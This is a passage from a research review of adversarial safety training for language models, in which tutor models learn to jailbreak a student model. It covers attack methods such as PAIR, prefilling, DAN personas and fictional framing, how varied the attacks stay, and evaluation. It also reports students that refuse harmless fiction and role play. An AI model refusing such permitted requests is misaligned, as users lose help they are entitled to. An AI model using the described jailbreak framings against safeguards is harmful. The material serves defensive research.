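Self-RedTeam's result on DAN needs particular caution because the reported figures differ. AdvGRPO's paper gives 36.6%, borrowed with a slight change from the 36.3% in AdvGame's paper, but Liu and colleagues themselves measured 22.2%. Self-RedTeam does better than AdvGRPO with either tutor if the 22.2% is used, but much worse if the 36.6% is used.

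Differences in how the teams ran the test also explain most of AdvGRPO's apparent advantage over AdvGame on harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their student with the smaller tutor complies with 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, against 81.2% for AdvGame's. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in their evaluation and 82.4% in that of Paulus and colleagues, so training left the first score unchanged and lowered the second by only 1.2 points.

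On current evidence, AdvGame is the stronger method for training this student, though its runs may use far more compute. A fair test would give both methods the same compute and assess both students with the same evaluation.

### Fine-tuning on the student's own refusals

GRPO has nothing to reinforce when an attack succeeds against the student every time. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second training stage that reuses the few good answers the student gave during GRPO.

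They trained a 14-billion-parameter tutor against Llama 3.1 8B without giving it any jailbreak examples, then collected about 800 of its successful attacks. The student trained with GRPO on these attacks and on about 800 plain harmful requests. Complying earned it 0. A refusal earned:

0.55 + 0.45 × quality

The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for refusals that give reasons and direct the user to safe information. Even the worst refusal scored well above compliance. After this stage, the student refused 48% of the attacks, up from none.

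In the second stage, the student answers each attack many times at a high sampling temperature, which makes its answers more varied. A classifier keeps only the refusals, and the best one becomes the target for supervised fine-tuning. If a student refuses an attack one time in ten, 20 samples will include at least one refusal 88% of the time. When no sample is a refusal, another language model writes one.

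Fine-tuning uses equal amounts of refusals of attacks, refusals of plain harmful requests, and helpful answers to ordinary requests. That makes two refusals for every helpful answer, although Markasserithodi and colleagues describe the mix as a one-to-one balance of harmful and harmless examples. The finished student refuses many harmless requests that involve fiction or role play.

The team then tested the student against five kinds of attack that were not used in its training: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP (which uses persuasion techniques) and translation into languages with little training data. Results are given as StrongREJECT scores, which are 0 for a refusal and otherwise rise to 1 as an answer becomes more convincing and specific. The table shows the average score over 100 requests from each of two benchmarks, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The last column is for a student trained in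 the same two stages, but with saved PAIR attacks instead of the tutor's.

| Attack | Untrained | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds | Trained on PAIR attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.248 | 0.138 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.086 | 0.478 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.093 | 0.535 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
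| Average | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.115 | 0.342 |

One round of CHASE reduced the average score by 43%, and three rounds reduced it by 76%. Training on PAIR attacks worked best against PAIR, but it reduced the average on the other four attacks by only 9%, compared with 51% for one round of CHASE, so the defenses learned from the tutor's attacks transferred much better. Like the PAIR attacks, the tutor's attacks were fixed within a round, so this experiment shows the value of a good source of attacks but doesn't test whether it helps to change them as the student learns. A team that expects PAIR attacks could reasonably train on both sets.

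The PAIR results also show that a lower score need not mean more refusals. The student refused 11% of PAIR's attacks on JailbreakBench both before training and after one round of CHASE. Its score fell from 0.705 to 0.565 only because its harmful answers became less convincing or specific. This may partly be a loss of general ability, since the student's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. By the third round, the refusal rate against PAIR had risen to 45%, which is better evidence of a defense.

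After one round, saved PAIR attacks written for other models had a 0% success rate against the student, as scored by JailbreakBench's own judge. When PAIR could adapt to this student, it avoided a refusal 89% of the time. The two results come from different judges, but the gap is a strong reason not to test only on saved attacks.

Sampling refusals and then fine-tuning on them is a sensible fix, but it's unclear how much this step contributes because Markasserithodi and colleagues don't compare the finished student with one trained with only GRPO or only fine-tuning. They also used StrongREJECT both to select refusals for training and to evaluate the result.

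### Grading every token

A score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a second model, called the teacher, evaluates each token. The teacher grades answers but writes no attacks, so it is not a tutor. In the two methods described here, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives a more helpful input.

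Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give the student a jailbreak and the teacher the plain harmful request behind it. The teacher usually refuses the plain request, so it assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a harmful answer. The student learns to answer the jailbreak as the teacher would answer the plain request. For each token of the student's answer, the training calculates:

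difference = ln(student's probability of the token) − ln(teacher's probability of the token)

Summed over the tokens and averaged over the student's own answers, these differences give the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training minimizes:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of Σ [ln student(token | jailbreak, answer so far) − ln teacher(token | plain request, answer so far)]

Suppose the student begins an answer with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.03. The difference in log probability is ln(20), or 3.0, and the update makes that opening less likely. If another rollout begins with "Sorry", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the difference is −1.6 and the update makes that opening more likely. The student gets this signal even if all its answers are harmful, in which case GRPO with pass-or-fail scores would give it none. However, the student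 can become no safer than the teacher is on the plain request.

Han and colleagues trained three students, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 100 harmful requests with PAIR jailbreaks. To test each finished student, they used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter attacker against it. The students resisted the attacks about 99% of the time on 100 other harmful requests.

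The paper gives contradictory results for the baseline, which was supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written refusals. According to the abstract, the fine-tuned students resisted attacks 87% of the time on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of the requests. The advantage of on-policy training is therefore either about 12 points or about 86. On-policy training also reduced general ability less than fine-tuning, which lowered one model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, by 28 points.

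Even the 99% figure may overstate how safe these students are. Unlike PAIR, which needs no reward training, an attacker that learns from rewards needs some early successes, and a student that refuses almost everything gives it hardly any. The attacker may then fail because it never learned, even if successful attacks exist.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an added instruction instead of a cleaner prompt. Its method, OPSA, steers the teacher toward refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The student never sees these instructions, so it has to learn the behavior in its weights.

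The instruction has to make the teacher safer than the student, or the student has nothing to learn from the teacher. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. They call this the teacher flip rate and use the instruction with the highest rate. Measuring it is quick because it requires no training. In a test with three instructions on each of three models, a higher flip rate always led to a safer student.

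OPSA's printed objective uses the forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first, instead of the reverse KL above. The forward KL penalizes the student most for assigning low probability to tokens that the teacher assigns high probability. In their training runs, however, Fu and colleagues gave the forward and reverse KL equal weight.

ThinkSafe, an earlier method, fine-tunes a model on safe answers that the model wrote in advance. OPSA and ThinkSafe were each used to train five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On a combined measure of harmful answers and over-refusal, OPSA did better with all five, by 4.0 points on average. The gain was 8.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model but only 0.3 for Qwen3-8B. OPSA's students also scored 3.0 points higher on average in mathematics, science and coding tests.

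OPSA's clearest success was against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the student's answer to commit it to complying. Attack success on the 8-billion-parameter R1 model was 8.2% with ThinkSafe and 0.4% with OPSA, and OPSA reduced it to zero on the two larger Qwen3 models. Fu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to OPSA concentrating its corrections on the start of the answer, the part that prefilling manipulates, because that is where the teacher and student disagree most. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher and the untrained student disagreed most in the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, and less after about 30.

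Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. The table gives PAIR's average success rate, in per cent.

| Student | Untrained | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 48.8 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 44.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

OPSA still made every model safer than it was before training. But averaged over the five models, PAIR succeeded 22.0% of the time against OPSA and 21.8% against ThinkSafe, so grading every token brought no overall benefit against this adaptive attack. On-policy training, in which the student learns from its own answers, can still use attacks that don't adapt. OPSA and consistency training each kept their training prompts fixed throughout.

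A live tutor could supply the missing attacks. The student could answer the tutor's rewrite of a seed, and the teacher could grade that answer against the seed alone. This would help when the student fails every time, and harmless seeds would teach it to keep helping when a request only looks suspicious. As with the seed-based reward of Wen and colleagues, unfaithful rewrites could teach the student to refuse harmless questions, so the tutor's rewrites would need a faithfulness check.

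## Keeping the attacks varied

A student can learn only from the attacks its tutor writes, and a tutor rewarded only for success tends to write the same few kinds. GRPO compares each attack with others on the same request, so a strategy that works can still become rarer if it succeeds slightly less often than another.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this process in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tutor that co-trained with a Phi-4-mini student. Late in training, about 85% of the tutor's attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded about 62% of the time, and the others about 52%. If every group had this mix, the average reward would be 0.605 and the standard deviation 0.489. Attacks with the common opening would get an average advantage of +0.03, and the others −0.17. Training would therefore make the other attacks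 rarer even though they worked more than half the time. Tava recorded similar advantages, near zero for the common opening and −0.12 to −0.18 for the rest.

The pressure toward less varied attacks starts early. In three earlier runs, the tutor's successful attacks on a request were more alike than its attacks on that request overall. This held at all 72 tutor updates, including the first.

A student repeatedly trained on one kind of attack may learn to refuse its framing instead of recognizing the harmful request inside it. An adaptive attacker could then succeed by changing the framing.

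### Three measures of variety

Word overlap is the simplest measure of variety. Self-BLEU is based on how many of the short word sequences in each attack also occur in the tutor's other attacks. A high score means the tutor repeats itself, although some papers reverse the scale.

Embedding similarity measures how close two attacks are in meaning. A separate model turns each attack into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance between two attacks is one minus that cosine, and the average distance over all pairs measures how varied the attacks are.

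The effective number of strategies starts from a classifier that assigns each attack to a strategy. If p is a strategy's share of the attacks, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

If an attacker uses four strategies equally often, the effective number of strategies is 4. It falls to 1.8 if one strategy accounts for 85% of attacks and the other three for 5% each.

Each measure can miss narrowing that another detects. In Tava's co-training run, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.211 to 0.109, while a measure of shared three-word sequences hardly changed. In one of the earlier runs, the tutor's mix of strategy families became more even, and the effective number of families, calculated here as 1 ÷ Σp², rose from 2.5 to 3.6. But attacks within the same family became more uniform, moving 37% closer together.

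Longer attacks tend to get higher embedding similarity scores, and tutors write longer attacks as training goes on, so a team should compare attacks of similar length. It should also use at least one measure of meaning and one of strategy.

### Frozen and learning students

Liu and colleagues found that tutors trained in self-play produced much more varied attacks than tutors trained against a frozen student. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics from WildTeaming. Against the frozen student, one tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks, and the effective number of strategies was 1.9. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number was 4.6. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity.

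They also found that the self-play attacks had a higher perplexity under the original model, 24.74 against 8.62. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so this is evidence that the attacks were unusual. It doesn't show that they were varied, because a tutor could repeat one unusual attack.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a learning student, unlike a frozen one, makes each of the tutor's favorite tactics less rewarding, which pushes the tutor toward others.

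But co-training doesn't always keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's tutors settled on a narrow set of framings. Tava set out to reproduce this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), and measured it in three co-training runs that trained the tutor with GRPO and the student with DPO. After 24 tutor updates and 12 student updates, the embedding spread of attacks on the same request had fallen by 37–39%, or by 28–32% after matching for length. Meanwhile, the tutor's first attack on a held-out request worked against the original student at most 4% of the time before training and 58–85% afterward. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

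Tava's follow-up directly compared co-training to training against a frozen student. A third run kept co-training but halved the tutor's learning rate. The table shows how much of the untrained tutor's embedding spread remained and what share of the tutor's attacks succeeded against the original student.

| Run | Spread left, update 12 | Spread left, update 24 | Success, update 12 | Success, update 24 |
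|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 89% | 55% | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen student | 50% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Co-training, half learning rate | 100% | 71% | 16% | 53% |

Updating the student delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but did not prevent it. Co-training appeared to protect variety after 12 updates, but made almost no difference after 24. The self-play result from Liu and colleagues could partly depend on when they stopped training.

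The tutor with the lower learning rate kept more variety at both points, but mostly because it had learned less. At checkpoints where 40–50% of attacks succeeded, it had kept 75% of its spread, less than the 93% kept by the ordinary co-trained tutor.

Each of Tava's three arms is a single run, so chance may explain some of the early gap. The co-training and frozen runs had identical setups until the first student update, but their spreads already differed by then. The frozen run also began with two unusually large updates to the tutor.

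The student in these runs was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimizer steps, and 57–65% of the tutor's training attacks still succeeded at the end. Self-RedTeam's students learned to resist nearly everything their tutors sent, which would put more pressure on a tutor to drop a favorite tactic. Self-RedTeam's tutor was also instructed to write diverse prompts and had thousands of seeds to work from, while Tava's tutor had no strategy guidance and worked from the same 96 requests throughout. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and nobody has tested them separately.

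### Making the tutor more random

GRPO tends to make a model's choice of each next token more predictable, so an obvious remedy is to keep that choice random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in tutors trained alone against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps.

The first adds a bonus for randomness in the first five tokens of an attack, which set the attack's strategy. The bonus applies only when randomness falls below a set level, and it grows when the tutor's rewards are low. It was hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept randomness moderate, but 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

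The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will make the tutor more or less random. It then rescales the two kinds of update so that their effects on randomness cancel out. The table gives the results for eight attacks on each test request.

| Measure | No remedy | Randomness bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success against GPT-4.1 | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
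| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed little. The bonus increased variety somewhat but made the attacks less successful. With OPEFO or no remedy, almost every sampled attack framed the request as part of a crime novel or thriller. With the bonus, the tutor also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface changes, since each still puts the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

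That judgment depends on how broadly one defines a strategy. It comes from reading sampled attacks rather than counting tactics, and a finer classification might show more benefit from the bonus. Still, randomness alone would fail because it varies the tutor's wording, but the reward still favors whichever framing works most often.

### Does variety make the student safer?

The best available test comes from Self-RedTeam's self-play runs without hidden reasoning, the private text that each role normally writes before its message. Liu and colleagues found that these runs produced the least varied attacks, even less varied than those from training against a frozen student. If variety were decisive, the resulting students should be clearly weaker. The table compares self-play runs without hidden reasoning ("no") and with it ("yes"), all without supervised data, in per cent.

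| Student | WildJailbreak attack success, no / yes | DAN attack success, no / yes | Harmless requests answered, no / yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 31.6 / 51.0 | 16.8 / 12.7 | 89.2 / 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.3 / 31.8 | 17.1 / 5.8 | 95.2 / 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 30.8 / 27.2 | 8.2 / 4.0 | 94.8 / 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.4 / 14.0 | 14.0 / 24.6 | 52.8 / 85.2 |
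| Llama 3.1, refusals removed | 6.2 / 53.6 | 4.5 / 53.7 | 47.0 / 91.8 |

The two 14-billion-parameter students were about equally robust. The one without hidden reasoning did slightly worse on WildJailbreak and DAN, and slightly better on the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest (4.7% against 5.4%) and HarmBench (3.1% against 4.6%). The Llama students without hidden reasoning look much safer, but that is because they refused about half of the harmless requests.

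Results on DAN offer some support for variety. All three Qwen students resisted it better when they had trained with hidden reasoning than without it. DAN's persona jailbreaks come from outside the training data, where varied practice ought to help most. But removing hidden reasoning also changes how the student answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tutor's variety.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks may explain why AdvGRPO's students remained weak against DAN. They did not test this by training a student against more varied attacks.

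The CHASE experiment is stronger evidence that narrow training can leave gaps, since the student trained on saved PAIR attacks gained little resistance to other kinds of attack. But the experiment compared attacks from different sources and didn't measure how varied either set was. More variety probably helps, but no published experiment establishes how much.

### Rewarding and assigning strategies

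A tutor could earn extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Only successful attacks should earn this bonus, or the tutor could collect it by writing unusual attacks that fail. Suppose each attack's novelty is scored from 0 to 1, and a successful attack earns 1 plus half its novelty, while a failed attack earns nothing. A familiar strategy with a novelty of 0.1 that works 62% of the time earns 0.65 on average. A newer one with a novelty of 0.6 that works 52% of the time earns 0.68, so training favors it. As the newer strategy becomes common, its novelty falls and it loses this advantage.

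Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a reward of this kind but have not tried it. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* compares its self-play method, SSP, with Jailbreak-R1, an attack model trained with an explicit reward for diversity. In attacks on six models, SSP had diversity scores of 0.946 to 0.972 without such a reward, and Jailbreak-R1 had scores of 0.943 to 0.973. Their success rates were also similar. The paper concludes that self-play is enough to produce varied strategies, but its diversity score is based on Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap. Tava's runs showed that such a measure can stay level while attacks converge in meaning, so the scores are weak evidence that the strategies varied.

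Another option is to give the tutor several instructions, each naming a different strategy. This could work well with GRPO if every attack in a group follows the same instruction. GRPO would then compare attacks only within one strategy, and because advantages sum to zero in each group, training would not favor one strategy over another. The tutor might still drift by ignoring its instruction, but AdvGRPO's prompt score already rewards following the assigned strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this among the options they have not explored. MACE's tree search also assigns strategies from outside, but it uses much more compute.

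Teams can also mix in attacks from other sources, such as public jailbreak collections. This exposes the student to styles the tutor has abandoned or never found, though it doesn't make the tutor's own attacks more varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest it as a direct way to address the weakness on DAN, again without testing it. As with any fixed attack set, several sources are better than one, and the team should reserve one for testing.

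### Cycling and replay

Even when attacks are varied at any one moment, the student can lose its resistance to old ones. Suppose the student learns to resist role play, so the tutor switches to hypothetical framing. Role play disappears from the training data, and the student's resistance to it may fade as updates for the new attacks change the same weights. The tutor can then return to role play and succeed again. This pattern, called cycling, can continue indefinitely while both sides appear to be learning.

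A change in the tutor's most frequent strategy is not enough to show cycling. In Tava's run with a frozen student, the tutor alternated between hypothetical framing and requests for the content in another format, even though the student could not learn or forget.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* gives forgetting as one reason for experience replay, which stores past failures and trains on them again. When the student's reward for an answer falls below a threshold, SSP stores the attack. When the tutor's reward falls below a threshold, it stores the seed, so that the tutor practises on requests it couldn't turn into successful attacks. It then chooses what to replay by priority:

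priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of stored items, n is how many times the method has replayed this item, and c sets the weight given to rarely used items. Suppose the store holds 100 attacks and c is 0.5. If the student last earned 0.25 on an attack that has had nine replays, that attack gets a priority of 1.09. If the student last earned 0.5 on an attack that has had no replays, that attack gets 1.57, so the method replays it first.

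The ablations suggest that replay helps. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, averaged over six attack methods.

| Student | No replay | Replay without priorities | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 3, 8 billion | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The full method did best with every student, though the priorities made little difference for Mistral. All the gains are small in absolute terms, and the published figures have no error margins. The success rate of an adaptive attack called SAA against the Vicuna student trained with the full method is also inconsistent, at 10.1% in the ablation but 5.1% in the main results.

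These experiments measure attack success at the end of training, not whether the student lost resistance along the way. SSP's design is also poorly suited to preventing forgetting. It scores the student again after each replay and removes the attack from the store if the reward reaches the threshold, so it no longer replays attacks that the student has learned to resist but could later forget. A simple change would be to keep a sample of these attacks and replay them occasionally.

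Continuing to train against older tutors can add more variety than replaying stored attacks, because an old tutor can write new attacks in its old style. At each step, the student would face either the current tutor or a randomly chosen earlier one. This needs little storage with a method such as AdvGRPO, since each saved tutor is only a set of add-on matrices. CoER, a method for defending agents against prompt injection, trains with a population of earlier tutors. There is still no evidence for this remedy in ordinary chat models.

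Saved tutors can reveal cycling even if the team never trains on them. The team saves both models at regular intervals, then has every saved tutor attack every saved student, using the same held-out requests and judge. The invented attack success rates below, in per cent, show what cycling would look like.

| Student saved at | Tutor from step 100 | Tutor from step 200 | Tutor from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
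| Step 100 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| Step 200 | 12 | 9 | 40 |
| Step 300 | 35 | 14 | 8 |

Against the tutor from the same stage of training, the student seems to improve steadily, from 10% to 9% to 8%. But the first column shows that it lost most of its resistance to the oldest tutor between steps 200 and 300. With 200 attacks per cell, that 23-point rise has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is very unlikely to be noise. If all the columns rose together, the student would have become weaker in general, and the more likely cause would be a fault in the reward or the update. When only the column for an old tutor rises, the team can bring that tutor back into training and run the comparison again.

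## Keeping the student helpful

Narrow attacks can leave gaps in a student's defenses and also make it less helpful. If most attacks are framed as fiction, the student can easily score well by refusing fiction, and may then refuse harmless stories too.

### Refusing by surface features

A student trained to refuse requests for help making a fake testimonial video may also start to associate refusal with "can you help me" and "create a video", even though the request is harmful only because the testimonial is fake. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

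To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. Before training, an uncensored Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up ones. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. Rewording the cleaned-up requests until they shared few details with the originals lowered this to 45.4%, so the model refused less often when requests were less like those in training, but it still refused many harmless ones.

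The kind of harmless example mattered more than the number. Xue and colleagues trained the same model with either about 22,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset or 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. Averaged over five sets of harmless test requests, the model refused 89.6% after training on the ordinary requests and 28.5% after training on the trigger-matched ones. The matched requests made the model slightly less safe, with average attack success of 4.4% instead of 0.5%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern.

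The size of the gap is doubtful. The Llama model trained with ordinary examples refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests the baseline was badly tuned. The paper also claims that matched examples brought refusals below the untrained model's level, but that level was 6.5%.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that the form of the training answers adds to the problem. When many answers open with the same stock refusal, the model can learn to associate that opening with the wording of harmful prompts instead of their intent.

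Reinforcement learning can create the same association through its rewards, even without written refusals. CHASE, which trains its student on a tutor's saved attacks, is a clear example. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the student on XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The student answered only 44.4%. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of those asking for definitions, but 24% of those with figurative language, 16% of those about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. Each type has only 25 questions, but the differences are too large to be noise. The student refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca requests, so a test on everyday questions would have missed the problem.

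Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern by arguing that most jailbreaks found in real use rely on pretending or role play. They also accept that the student responds to a request's framing rather than the intent behind it. The pattern is a reasonable trade-off for some products, but a poor one for a writing assistant.

They left harmless requests out of the GRPO stage because the untrained model already answered them well, so they would have provided almost no signal. But this is true only at the start of training. Once the student begins to refuse some harmless stories, its answers to them earn different rewards, and GRPO can correct the mistake. This works only if the harmless requests resemble the attacks, because the student would keep scoring well on ordinary ones.

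### Harmless seeds that look suspicious

The tutor supplies such requests by rewriting harmless seeds. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, harmless rewrites make up a quarter of the student's prompts. For a harmless seed, the tutor is told to write a prompt that is built like a jailbreak but contains no harmful intent.

Self-RedTeam's rewards show why this helps, since a refusal can earn 2 on a harmful prompt but 0 on a harmless one. If every fictional prompt in training is harmful, refusing all fiction earns the maximum average of 2, and the student gains nothing by looking for the request inside the story. If half of them are harmless, refusing all fiction averages 1, and the student has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to reach 2.

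Harmful and harmless requests therefore have to be balanced within each framing, not just across the whole batch. AdvGRPO's batches are half harmless, but its tutor rewrites only harmful requests, so every disguised request is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which have the form of jailbreaks. The student answered 99.2% of them before training, 95.6% after training with a 7-billion-parameter tutor, and 88.8% after training with a 14-billion-parameter one. On XSTest, training with the larger tutor lowered the share answered by only 2 points, from 95.6% to 93.6%.

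AdvGRPO's helpfulness score during training came from plain harmless requests, so it could not show whether the model was starting to refuse more disguised harmless requests. The ablations have a similar limitation because they measured compliance only on XSTest.

The direct evidence for rewriting harmless seeds is weaker than the argument for it. Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student answered 94.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts without supervised data and 97.9% with it. AdvGRPO's student answered a similar 95.6% with the smaller tutor. Neither team tested its method both with and without the harmless rewrites.

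### Why the benchmark matters

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with two other defenses that work on a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to stay safe anyway. Circuit breakers retrain the activations associated with harmful answers so that the model can't continue those answers. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the last column is the conversational win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

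| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 54.0 | 92.4 | 98.4 | 24.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 82.4 | 9.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 31.2 | 5.0 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 25.7 |
| Self-play with supervised data | 19.2 | 21.3 | 94.8 | 90.8 | 22.0 |

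Latent adversarial training produced a model that refused almost every question in XSTest. Poor settings may partly explain this, since Liu and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to details such as which layers it alters. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, XSTest compliance fell less, from 94.8% to 55.2%, compared with 96.4% compliance under self-play.

Circuit breakers performed better than the paper's summary of "limited impact" suggests. On Llama, they preserved helpfulness about as well as self-play and did much better against DAN's persona jailbreaks, but were weaker on WildJailbreak. On Qwen, they had almost no effect.

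The model that refused nearly all of XSTest still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The Llama student trained by self-play without hidden reasoning showed the opposite pattern, answering 98.5% of XSTest but only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. An over-refusal figure means little without its benchmark, because XSTest mainly measures refusals triggered by alarming words in short questions, while WildJailbreak measures refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak.

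Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning with preventing this collapse, comparing the 52.8% with 93.6% for the full method, which also adds supervised examples. Hidden reasoning alone raised the figure to 85.2%, and the examples account for the rest. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose with each addition, so part of the gain came from the student becoming less cautious. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, hidden reasoning alone changed compliance by less than a point.

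XSTest scores also depend on who runs the test, as in the comparison of AdvGRPO with AdvGame. Liu and colleagues measured 96.0% compliance for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, while Paulus and colleagues measured 82.8% for the same model.

### General ability

A student can agree to every harmless request and still answer badly. The table shows, in per cent, how Self-RedTeam's variants affected the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

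| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 37.7 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Static prompts | 22.5 | 68.5 | 78.9 |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning | 21.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| Static prompts and supervised data | 35.5 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning and supervised data | 38.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 |

The hidden-reasoning format is a more likely cause of the fall in AlpacaEval scores than attack training alone. Self-play without hidden reasoning exposed the student to a tutor's attacks but didn't reduce its conversational ability. Training on static prompts without a tutor reduced it almost as much as self-play with hidden reasoning, and the static run appears to have used the same reasoning format. A reward that ignores answer quality would not correct this decline. In all five of Self-RedTeam's students,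 the version trained without hidden reasoning kept more of its conversational ability than the version trained with it.

The supervised data consists of 30,000 examples, half from WildJailbreak's plain harmless requests and half from HelpSteer3, a public collection of general requests. The untrained model answers each request. In a new session, it is given the request and its answer, and writes reasoning that could have led to that answer. A classifier removes harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which make up less than 3% of the total. Each training update combines reinforcement learning with imitation of these examples, which pulls the student back toward the way it used to answer.

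This fully restored the Qwen students' AlpacaEval scores but not Llama's, which finished at 21.4%, down from 24.7% before training. It recovered less than half of what the 14-billion-parameter student had lost on IFEval and made that student easier to attack.

CHASE used ready-made Alpaca answers instead of the student's own. Its student's MT-Bench score fell mostly in categories that depend on reasoning, and only a little in coding and information extraction. Imitating another model's answers may have contributed to the drop, though the experiment can't separate that from the effect of safety training.

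MMLU scores showed none of the damage to Self-RedTeam's students. A model can still choose the right option when its written answers have become worse. This weakens Bullwinkel and colleagues' conclusion that AdvGRPO preserves general ability, because three of their four tests measure knowledge, factual accuracy or reasoning in much the same way. The results on the fourth, IFBench, which tests instruction following, are more reassuring. The score fell from 31.3% to 29.7% with the smaller tutor and stayed at 31.3% with the larger one. However, the team did not test open conversation.

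### A second model that advises the student

A second model can support the student instead of attacking it. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, in which an adviser helps the student correct its answers during both training and use.

The student first answers the user's prompt. The adviser writes private reasoning about the answer, labels the answer as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory, and writes advice. If the answer is satisfactory, it goes to the user. Otherwise the student receives the advice and answers again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

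The student earns 1 for an answer that is safe and does not over-refuse, and 0 for any other. The adviser's reward is:

adviser's reward = a × improvement × label + b × label + c × format

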